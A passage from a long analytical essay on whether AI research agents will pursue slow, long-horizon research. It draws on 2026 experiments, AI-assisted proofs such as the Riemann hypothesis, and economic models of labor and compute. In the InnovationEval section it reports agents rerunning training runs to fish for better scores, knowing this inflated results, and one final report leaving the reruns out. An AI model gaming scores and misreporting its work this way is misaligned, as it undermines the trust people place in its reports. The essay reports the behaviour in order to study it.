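|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 | −7.5% |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | −21% |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | −22% |
| Estimated impact, based on citations of similar papers | 0.387 | 0.492 | −21% |

The difference in breadth is small but appears in 11 of the 12 fields, with mathematics as the exception. The agents' tendency to stay near their starting point is stronger. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method.

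Four of the five models were small open ones. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas, even though it was the only model whose ideas matched human papers on estimated impact. Better models may therefore have better ideas without having more varied ones. However, the study compares untested proposals with finished papers by many different people, whose plans may have changed over months of work. Agents that run experiments might also move further from their original ideas.

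For slow research, this narrowness probably matters most when a direction begins. An agent that rarely asks new questions can still spend years on an old one if someone has written it down, but it's less likely to start an unusual direction that nobody has tried.

Running more copies of the same model doesn't solve the problem. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that copies share the same biases. A hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than "an Einstein and a Bohr."

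Suppose ten agents work on ten different slow directions, each with a 10% chance of success. If the chances are independent, at least one direction succeeds 65% of the time. Suppose instead that the agents share a bias that has a 50% chance of ruining all ten directions, and that each direction has a 20% chance of success otherwise. Each direction still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 45%. With a hundred agents on a hundred such directions, at least one success would be almost certain if the chances were independent, but a shared bias would still ruin every direction half the time.

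Trammell expects this to change, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a human brain, and could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, however, suggests that the lack of diversity may be built into current models. Mixing models helps a little. In Tang and Yang's study, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers.

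A lab can also insist on variety. Chen and colleagues reran two of their searches, letting agents train a model only after an AI judge rated the proposed method surprising enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, above the human ideas in both cases. Scores on the main benchmarks were as good or better. In a separate behavioral test, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So someone has to require agents to explore more widely, but they can do it with little loss in performance, at least on these two problems.

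People who use AI tools may be narrowing their research as well. According to a University of Chicago summary, a study of 41.3 million papers found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, but that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.6%. Scientists who use AI move toward areas with plenty of data, where the tools can show measurable progress. If the same people choose directions for research agents, they may not supply the variety that the agents lack.

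### Handing unfinished work to later researchers

If agents mostly build on what they start from, the material people leave them matters a great deal. Vladimir Nesov (2025) uses this idea in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* to defend slow work on AI alignment. He argues that research needing decades is worth doing even if AI becomes very powerful within years, as many people in the field expect, because AI researchers could finish it. Even a "hopelessly incomplete" research agenda could direct them toward a problem, and without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. He thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals and decision-making, which has few short-term uses.

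On this view, a slow direction only needs to be ready for someone else to continue by the time its human funding ends, which is much easier than producing useful results by then.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that the agents will pursue a direction only if AI lab leaders choose it or defer to agents who do. Jurkovic argued that researchers with an unpopular agenda should therefore work on its credibility, or "all the work will likely have been for nothing." John Wentworth disagreed that lab leaders would matter much. He argued that no lab stays far ahead for long, so as long as one of them keeps selling access to its best models, outside researchers can use them for whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira answered that labs still have far more computing power than anyone else. Once AI can automate research, he expects labs to use more of that power on their own projects than they sell, leaving outsiders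 unable to compete. He therefore thinks slow research would still need lab leaders' support.

Who is right probably depends on the kind of research. A theory project needs little besides labor, so a few people with access to a good model could keep it alive without a lab's permission. Agent foundations is largely theory, which favors Wentworth in the case Nesov cares about most. Teixeira's argument is stronger for directions that involve training large models. He also raises the concern that even if outsiders have the access to finish a slow safety project, it may come too late if the labs' work on more capable AI moves faster.

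The objection from opportunity cost is harder to answer. Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepts that a half-finished paper is better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but asks how much better. If time is short, deep theory takes hours away from policy work and from making existing systems safer. He guesses that short timelines make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful. He also worries that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov's argument.

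The factor of ten is only a guess, but some experimental evidence supports both of his main concerns. The agents that Liu and colleagues studied could get stuck inside earlier attempts. In the follow-up experiment by Chen and colleagues, 30 runs that started from experienced safety researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method shared the same core mechanism. But these problems had a large literature, which all the agents began by reading. An unfinished agenda could make more of a difference in a field like agent foundations, where there is much less to read.

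Early work is easier to justify when later agents couldn't quickly redo it. One reply to Nesov gives the example of research on aging, much of which consists of collecting data about very slow processes. An agent in 2035 may be able to reconstruct a half-finished theory in an afternoon, but it can't collect blood samples from the previous ten years.

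## What happened in fields where labor was the main cost?

Mathematics and software verification require little equipment, so labor is most of their cost. Computers can also check much of the work cheaply. If slow research projects are abandoned mainly because labor is expensive, AI labor should have helped these fields first. In 2026, AI systems did take only days or weeks to finish work in these fields that experts had expected to take years or decades.

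AI can help a slow project either by keeping it going through years with few results or by shortening it so much that nobody needs to be patient. Suppose a funder reviews its projects every year and closes a fifth of those without results. A seven-year project has a 26% chance of surviving the six reviews before it finishes. If agents finish it in two weeks, it never faces a review. But the funder is no more patient than before, so this doesn't help a ten-year clinical trial that agents can't speed up.

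Long-horizon bets also tend to carry both the risk that the team won't reach its goal and the risk that the goal will turn out not to be worth much. Someone trying to prove a famous theorem mainly faces the first risk.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property for every input. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying it took 20 person-years (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025), which few organizations could afford.

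In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. According to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (OpenNET, 2026), the project automatically converted OSS-Fuzz's existing tests into formal statements. Claude then had to prove that each test program would never crash on any input. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

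| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | Compiled test programs of about 18,000 instructions each |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| What the proof guarantees | The kernel does what its specification says | The test programs don't crash from memory errors on inputs up to 64 MB |
| Source of the specification | Experts wrote it | Existing tests |

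The guarantee for the libraries is much narrower. An image decoder that always returned the wrong picture could pass, as long as it never crashed. The proof also doesn't cover functions that the test program doesn't use. The seL4 proof rules out wrong behavior as well as crashes, at least where the specification is right. Claude did prove something closer to this for one piece of software, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard.

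At seL4's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. That figure greatly overstates the labor saved, since people would have written shorter proofs, but verifying 123 libraries this way would still have taken more labor than any team was going to put in.

AI shortened this work rather than sustaining it, and people already knew the goal was worthwhile because memory errors are a common way for attackers to break into software. Proof-writing also suits AI unusually well. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

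Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that cheaper proofs have moved the bottleneck to specifying and modeling the software. Anthropic largely avoided that bottleneck by reusing tests. Tolmach and Klaus also say that their company, Runtime Verification, now takes on targets that "would have been out of reach a few years ago." The company sells verification, so it has a reason to sound optimistic, but harder targets are what we would expect if expensive labor had been holding back ambitious projects.

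### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics, with a $1 million prize. AI's first serious attempt at it looked a lot like a probe.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic AI model advances understanding of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the employee had limited mathematical training and that Claude tested 650 ideas. The run lasted several days and used 60 sub-agents, which generated 31 million tokens, according to *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis*. An unreleased model has no list price, but at $50 per million tokens, that output would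 have cost $1,550, or about $2.40 per idea. Input tokens would have cost extra.

Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are where Riemann expected (the previous bound was 41.6%), but it didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago."

About three months later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers compiled it and ran several independent checkers, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

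Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as late as July and around 2035 just before the announcement (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The experts were too pessimistic, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and a funder who had followed their opinion after the August attempt would have dropped the problem.

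The successful effort was longer and more directed than the August run. According to Mowshowitz, the timeline in Alpöge's announcement covers 41 days, from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16. Alpöge writes that he used an analogy with a simpler problem to guide the work to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line." Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise. Neither the cost of the effort nor the number of approaches that Alpöge and Claude dropped appears to be public.

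Six weeks, or even the "months" of guided work that Quanta describes elsewhere, is short for a problem that had been open for 167 years, so this is mostly a case of shortening too. But it also resembles the shelved project that becomes worth reopening when something changes. OpenAI's result was one such change. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers on the same day, and that most of the results came from a single prompt. If the timeline reflects what Alpöge built on, many short trials provided part of the starting point for a much deeper project, whereas in the pessimistic argument the two only compete for money.

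### Finishing what people had started

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where a tiny part of the fluid starts to move infinitely fast. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had found one, reportedly after spending millions of dollars. Quanta Magazine reported that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced one 12 hours earlier. In November the pair announced a stronger solution, again with heavy use of AI.

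In both months, Alpöge and Buckmaster used approaches that others had already outlined. Their September work extended one that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Tao (2026). For the November result, they built an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact one lies nearby. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes this strategy as "one of the expected paths". People had kept working in these directions for years, and AI helped finish the work. Nesov hopes for roughly the same outcome for unfinished alignment research, although fluid dynamics had a famous prize problem to attract attention and agent foundations doesn't.

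Fermat's Last Theorem shows the difference between the two kinds of help more clearly. Andrew Wiles made a long-horizon bet by working on a proof for seven years. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude translated the proof into Lean in 11 days in September 2026. People had expected the translation to take years. But Claude started with a proof that mathematicians had accepted for decades, so it faced little of the uncertainty that Wiles did.

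Mathematicians used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to try 67 problems in several areas. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The system let a small team work on far more problems, but none of them would have needed years of funding.

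### Rebuilding old video games

Hobbyists have spent years reconstructing the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. In the strictest version, the new code must compile to a file identical to the original program. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) reported that AI had made the work much faster. On October 15, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the project's community.

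AI clearly shortened these projects, but they were not quite long-horizon bets. A game consists of thousands of functions, and volunteers can rebuild many of them separately and compare each one with the original, so a team that is 30% finished can prove it. The projects took years because there was a lot to do, but little of it had to be done in sequence, so many workers could do it at once. The goal was also fixed, since the finished game already existed. Cheap labor helps enormously with work like this, but that is weak evidence about projects whose first useful result comes in year five.

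### Slow projects that someone overtakes

Shortening one project can make others harder to sustain. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the Riemann hypothesis without AI. According to Torres, this was a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a milder version of this experience in September, when outside events forced them to publish far earlier than they intended.

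Suppose a mathematician starts a seven-year project, and each year there is a 30% chance that someone with a better AI system solves the problem first. The mathematician has only an 8% chance of finishing first. It may be better to wait. If a project would take five years by hand, but an AI system available in two years could do it in a month, someone who waits for the system finishes almost three years earlier. In fields where AI is improving this fast, people may start fewer long projects even as results that used to take decades arrive more often.

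Whether that is a loss depends partly on what the long project would have produced along the way. Tao warned in September that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it "as a source of further advances." He thinks the answer has little direct use in predicting weather or designing anything, so most of the value was in the methods people would have developed to reach it. The Riemann proof raises a similar problem. Written versions run to more than 250,000 pages, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, so a long project remains after the proof. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for this kind of work and less for being first.

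Faster work could also free people for projects of their own, as Wen and colleagues hope. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, took several months of leave before the birth of his first child. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he writes that having no particular assignment encouraged him to try more experimental ideas. One result was a checker for Lean proofs that comes with its own proof of correctness. Volunteers used it on the Riemann proof soon after he finished the checker. His experience shows what an expert may do when nobody is waiting for a result, but it covers only one person and one productive summer, and he had the time because of leave, not AI.

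### Will other fields follow?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that they will. Earlier in the year, Patel expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts more narrowly that the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test," which he thinks includes making better AI. Williams considers that possible, but says such ability also might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

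The speed of this change is a good reason to take Patel seriously. In August there was no visible progress on the Riemann hypothesis, and by late November it was a theorem, so a field's current lack of AI breakthroughs is weak evidence about the following year. But mathematics had advantages that many slow fields lack. Alpöge and Claude didn't need laboratory experiments, nobody doubted the problem's importance, and a computer could confirm the result in a day.

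Even within mathematics, some bets don't have those advantages. Someone who invents a new concept may not learn for a very long time whether it was worth inventing. In a June conversation with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, Patel discussed how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. An agent could work out the consequences of a new concept much faster than people, which might shorten that wait. But it would still need some way to tell which consequences matter, and a Lean checker can't provide that because it only checks whether proofs are correct.

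## Do today's AI research agents persist or give up early?

A computer can check whether an agent's proof is correct. In most other research, the agent has to judge for itself whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or only that the test was too small. Agents judged this badly in several experiments in 2026. They dropped ambitious ideas after weak tests and kept refining modest ones after the gains had stopped, sometimes within the same project.

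### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. They call this a shadow evaluation. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' answers as if reviewing them for a conference.

Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate, before anyone knows the right answers. The authors wrote the research questions without hinting at a solution and helped set budgets they thought were large enough.

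Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8. Besides the $3,000 for model use, it had computing credits and full web access. Its six days included a one-day extension. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment and hand work to subagents, which start with a clean memory.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem on their own. Both graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but rejected both papers.

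| | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent settled on an approach | After 5 hours, having planned 42 | 40 hours earlier than planned |
| Share of the $3,000 used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Grade from the original authors | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The personality agent had planned to compare three methods, but it tried one, got some basic positive results and ignored the other two. It had also set out to show that the traits it trained would carry over to behaviors it hadn't trained, but it dropped that claim when an early test found no effect. It settled on a different claim, which a fairer comparison with a rival method overturned days later.

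The detector agent gave up its ambitious aim early. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of this kind could work, and spent most of its remaining time revising a paper with that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

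The researchers had tried to prevent this, because agents in their pilot runs had also settled too early. For the main runs, they barred the agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that the agent had explored enough and waived the rule. The rule didn't help, perhaps because an agent that isn't allowed to write can still spend the time running more experiments on an idea it has already chosen.

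### Did a shortage force them to stop?

These two agents could have done more work. Their instructions encouraged them to use the whole budget, but they spent only $7 to $8 an hour on the model over the six days and had computing left over. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour. The models learned from text written by people, and a person with seven hours left may sensibly decide it is too late to change much, but an agent could revise the paper hundreds of times in that period.

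In a repeat of the detector project, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, produced a similar paper. Its experiments were too small, and it contributed nothing new. But this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, about $60 an hour, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving from one hypothesis to another and began testing one at a larger scale only when little was left. Cheaper labor might have helped here, since the agent could have afforded to finish the larger test. Only the first model underspent, but both judged ambitious ideas on weak evidence.

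It's harder to say whether the agents abandoned those ideas prematurely, because nobody continued the work to see if it would have paid off. The ideas resembled the original authors' early approaches, and those authors ended up with papers worth submitting, which suggests the agents may have quit too soon. But the authors may have dropped the same approaches for better reasons. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have pushed the detector agent toward its negative conclusion.

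The study had only five runs, including two pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A software bug forced the detector agent to restart its session 14 times and the personality agent five times, and each restart lost some of what the agent had learned. The bug is probably not the main reason the agents failed, because both failed in much the same way even though one restarted far more often. The lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Ten of the twelve collaborators they surveyed in advance expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't.

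### Giving up on a method that works

An experiment by Epoch AI comes closer to showing premature abandonment directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe InnovationEval, a test in which agents try to invent a training technique as good as a recently published one. The published technique, SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method and Fable 5 achieved none, after adjusting for slower training and excluding gains from outside the rules.

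Newer models came out before Epoch finished, and they seemed to have memorized the SDPO paper during training. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. In this case we know the direction was good. The experiments may have failed because of a mistake in the agent's code, but then it should have looked for the mistake instead of dropping the method. GPT-6 Astra, which also seemed to know the paper, kept a partial version of SDPO and got the highest score of any model in the test.

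These were single attempts, so they don't show how often agents make this mistake, only that an agent can know a good idea and still fail to stick with it. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, and the model still didn't match the published result.

In the same test, Fable 5 and Sol also persisted in a way that achieved nothing. When they couldn't improve their methods, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Both agents understood that this would inflate their results, and Sol's final report left the reruns out. The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest and dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them. They gave up early partly because of good scientific habits combined with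 bad tests.

### Staying too long with a weak idea

Impatience and stubbornness also appeared together in an earlier benchmark. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the code from five papers that AI conferences had singled out, removed each paper's new method, and asked an agent to beat the older methods that remained. The agent used GPT-5 and had one GPU for up to 24 hours. It beat the older methods in one of 15 runs, and its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. The researchers list impatience and overconfidence in weak hypotheses among its main faults.

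The agent attempted each task three times. On that task, the one successful run also beat the human researchers' own solution, while the other two failed to beat the older methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of seven leading models on 36 long research and engineering tasks, likewise found that results varied substantially from run to run. Whether an idea survives may therefore depend a lot on chance. If labor is cheap, a lab can partly compensate by giving the same direction to several agents and keeping the best result, but only if it can tell which result is best.

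GPT-5 is an old model by now, and a day on one chip is short for research. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial at Amazon, where agents ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on the system that recommends books to customers. The agents repeatedly edited a training program or its settings, ran the program, and kept the changes that improved a score. An experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs in one project and 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU in the other. The longer experiments cost about 760 times as much.

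In the expensive project, the agents' recommendations included a customer's next purchase 1.82 times as often as those of a version that engineers had spent four weeks tuning. But the agents kept working on directions that were exhausted. In the cheap project, where the hand-tuned version scored 0.348, one agent spent five experiments in a row on an old design, and the score moved by no more than 0.008 in either direction. Another agent tried an additional training objective ten times for a negligible gain before the run was ended.

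The agents also didn't weigh what they might learn from an experiment against its cost. According to Chandran and colleagues, they treated a 15-hour run on several GPUs as no more consequential than a 30-minute test. But both economic arguments about cheap labor assume that whoever decides whether to continue a project compares its cost with the expected return. If agents don't, cheaper labor won't change when they stop, only how much work their owner can afford to let them do, and the owner will have to decide when they should stop.

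### How one weakness could cause both faults

An agent that is bad at judging what a result shows could both give up too soon and refine too long, so these faults may not have separate causes such as impatience and stubbornness.

Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of working. The agent runs a quick test that comes out well for 40% of the ideas that work and 10% of those that don't. If the test goes badly, the idea's chance of working falls only to 22%, because most good ideas fail this test too. That is still just enough to continue the continual-learning project from earlier, which needed roughly a 20% chance. An agent that treats the bad result as proof that the idea is wrong will drop it by mistake.

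If the same test goes well, the idea's chance of working rises to 63%, which is encouraging but too low to justify ignoring the alternatives. The personality agent seems to have made both mistakes within its first ten hours. It ignored two methods because a third had shown some early promise, and it dropped its most ambitious claim because of one early failure.

Random variation can also lead an agent to persist with an exhausted idea. Suppose an agent tries ten equally good variants of an idea, whose scores differ only by chance. On average, about two of the nine later variants will set a new record. If the agent keeps whatever scores best, it will seem to be making progress when it isn't. Amazon's expensive project guards against this by keeping a change only if it beats the previous best by a set margin.

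Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra misread a result during Epoch AI's tests of whether AI can do its employees' work. Astra ran a small experiment on other models but didn't let them write enough text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This would have misled someone deciding whether to continue that line of research, even though the text limit takes a minute to fix.

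If poor judgment is the cause, telling agents to persist would reduce one fault and worsen the other. The personality agent would have benefited from testing all three of its methods properly, but Amazon's agents would have spent even more time on ideas that had stopped improving. Better judgment would reduce both faults because agents would run a larger test before dropping a promising idea and check whether a small gain is real before building on it.

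Other causes probably contribute. One of Amazon's written instructions warned against training for 100 passes through the data because it had already failed, but agents found reasons to expect a different result and tried it at least six times across several runs. Limited memory explains some of that. Some collaborators on the shadow evaluations blame the failures there on a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. Those explanations overlap with poor judgment, since an agent that wrongly believes it has answered the question has little reason to look for new ideas or use the rest of its budget.

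### Will newer models fix this?

The shadow evaluations used models that already have successors, and they contain some evidence that better AI reduces these faults. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, and the agents returned much worse papers within a few days. With extended reasoning, they read the literature more carefully and kept working until closer to the deadline.

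Newer models also do more than adjust what they are given, at least when a task has a clear score. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models that tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the existing training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts on set research problems.

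Results on more open-ended work are mixed. Epoch grades models on the same criteria it uses for its employees. In October, the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable's 17-point gain is large for one month, although part of it could come from differences between the two rounds. But none of the six models tested in November met Epoch's standard on any task, and in research tasks they still relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas.

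A model can also improve without getting better at using a large budget. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) had agents work out an AI judge's hidden preferences by submitting attempts and studying the scores. The agents could request only a limited number of scores, and by default they didn't make full use of this allowance. Fable 5 did better than every other model when scores were scarce, but with the largest allowance it didn't improve further and finished at about the level of the much older Opus 4.6. The result with the largest allowance is probably more important for long-horizon research, because a funder who commits to a slow direction needs an agent that can turn additional resources into progress.

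Choosing the next experiment is also different from choosing a direction. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. If that is true in other fields, agents may soon run good tests of a research direction that is slow to pay off, while people still have to decide whether it deserves years of work.

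The newer models seem to have made more progress on designing experiments than on knowing when to give up. But the evidence on giving up is thin, and some of it may understate what the models can do. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have hurt its results in InnovationEval. They plan to repeat their own experiment on more papers with stronger models, including Fable 5.

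### Will better scaffolds fix it?

A scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, can easily stop an agent from quitting early. In the repeat of the detector project, each time the agent stopped with budget left, the scaffold sent it back to work with a new review of its paper. On one benchmark of AI training, a person instead prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before time ran out. These methods keep an agent working, but they don't improve its judgment about which idea to work on. The detector agent still ran small tests, and it spent all its money before its time was up.

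After Fable 5 had studied the failures in the pilot runs, the researchers also asked it to improve the scaffold. Like the agents, it read too much into a small sample, making sweeping changes on the basis of a single run. None of the changes seemed to fix the underlying problems.

Amazon's approach was more successful. In the expensive project, Chandran and colleagues added a critic, a separate agent that steps in when the best score has barely improved over the last five experiments. It reads the history and gives the main agent one new strategic direction. The researchers believe that without the critic, the main agent would have kept combining the same compressed data indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues' system avoided a similar problem by discarding old conversations and keeping only the evidence. *Beyond Final Scores* found that the choice of scaffold affects how stable an agent's performance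 is.

However, a critic like Amazon's could harm a long-horizon bet. A slow direction may show no improvement for dozens of experiments before it succeeds, so the critic would prompt the agent to move on as if the direction were exhausted. Five experiments without progress were a reasonable sign that Amazon's agent was stuck. For a slower project, someone would have to set a much longer limit or define signs of progress for the critic to check before the score improves.

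## Is compute what forces early abandonment?

The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up while they still had computing credits, so a shortage of compute can't explain why they stopped. But their experiments were small. A company that tests ideas on large models has a limited number of chips and usually more ideas than it can run, and cheap labor gives it even more ideas. It may move chips from a slow research direction to faster ones even when the slow one's labor costs almost nothing.

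Whether a compute shortage forces researchers to abandon bets early depends on how well labor can replace compute. If agents can learn the same thing from fewer or smaller experiments, cheap labor eases the shortage. Otherwise, it mostly adds to the experiments waiting for compute.

### How labor and compute combine

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. The version that people usually apply to AI research is

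*Y* = (*aL*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*C*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

where *Y* is the pace of research, *L* is labor, *C* is experimental compute and *a* is the weight on labor. The value of *r* shows how easily one input can replace the other. When *r* is 1, a lab can do without either input if it has enough of the other. When *r* is below zero, each input needs the other, and adding more of only one eventually stops helping.

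Suppose *a* is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and a lab then gets 900 times as much labor but no more compute. The pace of research starts at 1 and rises to:

| *r* | With 900 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 (in the limit) | 30 | No ceiling |

At *r* = −1, a slow research direction that depends on experiments gains little from the added labor, because agents write the code and analyze the results almost immediately but still have to wait for chips. The chips also become about four times as valuable to the lab. Before the labor arrived, giving up 1% of its compute would have reduced the lab's output by 0.5%. Now it reduces output by nearly 1%, and that output is twice as large.

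This can make a slow project more expensive than it was when labor was costly. The continual-learning project from earlier needed $2 million of labor, $1.2 million of compute and $800,000 of evaluation. With free labor and chips worth four times as much, it costs $5.6 million instead of $4 million. To break even, it now needs a 28% chance of a success worth $20 million, up from 20%. A lab that can rent more chips at the old price avoids this problem, but if many labs want them at once, the price will go up.

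As *r* approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of labor times compute, so research goes 30 times as fast and an extra chip-hour produces 30 times as much as before. This is fine for a slow direction that can replace most of its experiments with careful thinking. Otherwise, the lab has more to gain by using the direction's chips elsewhere. Easy substitution therefore speeds up research as a whole, but it can make a lab less willing to wait for a direction that needs a lot of compute.

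### Can labor replace compute in AI research?

Most estimates of *r* come from other industries. They range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Tom Davidson's essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). If the estimate for American manufacturing, −0.4, also held for AI research, research could reach at most about six times its current pace, no matter how many researchers joined.

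Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because the industrial estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, so they are weak evidence about a 900-fold change. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher.

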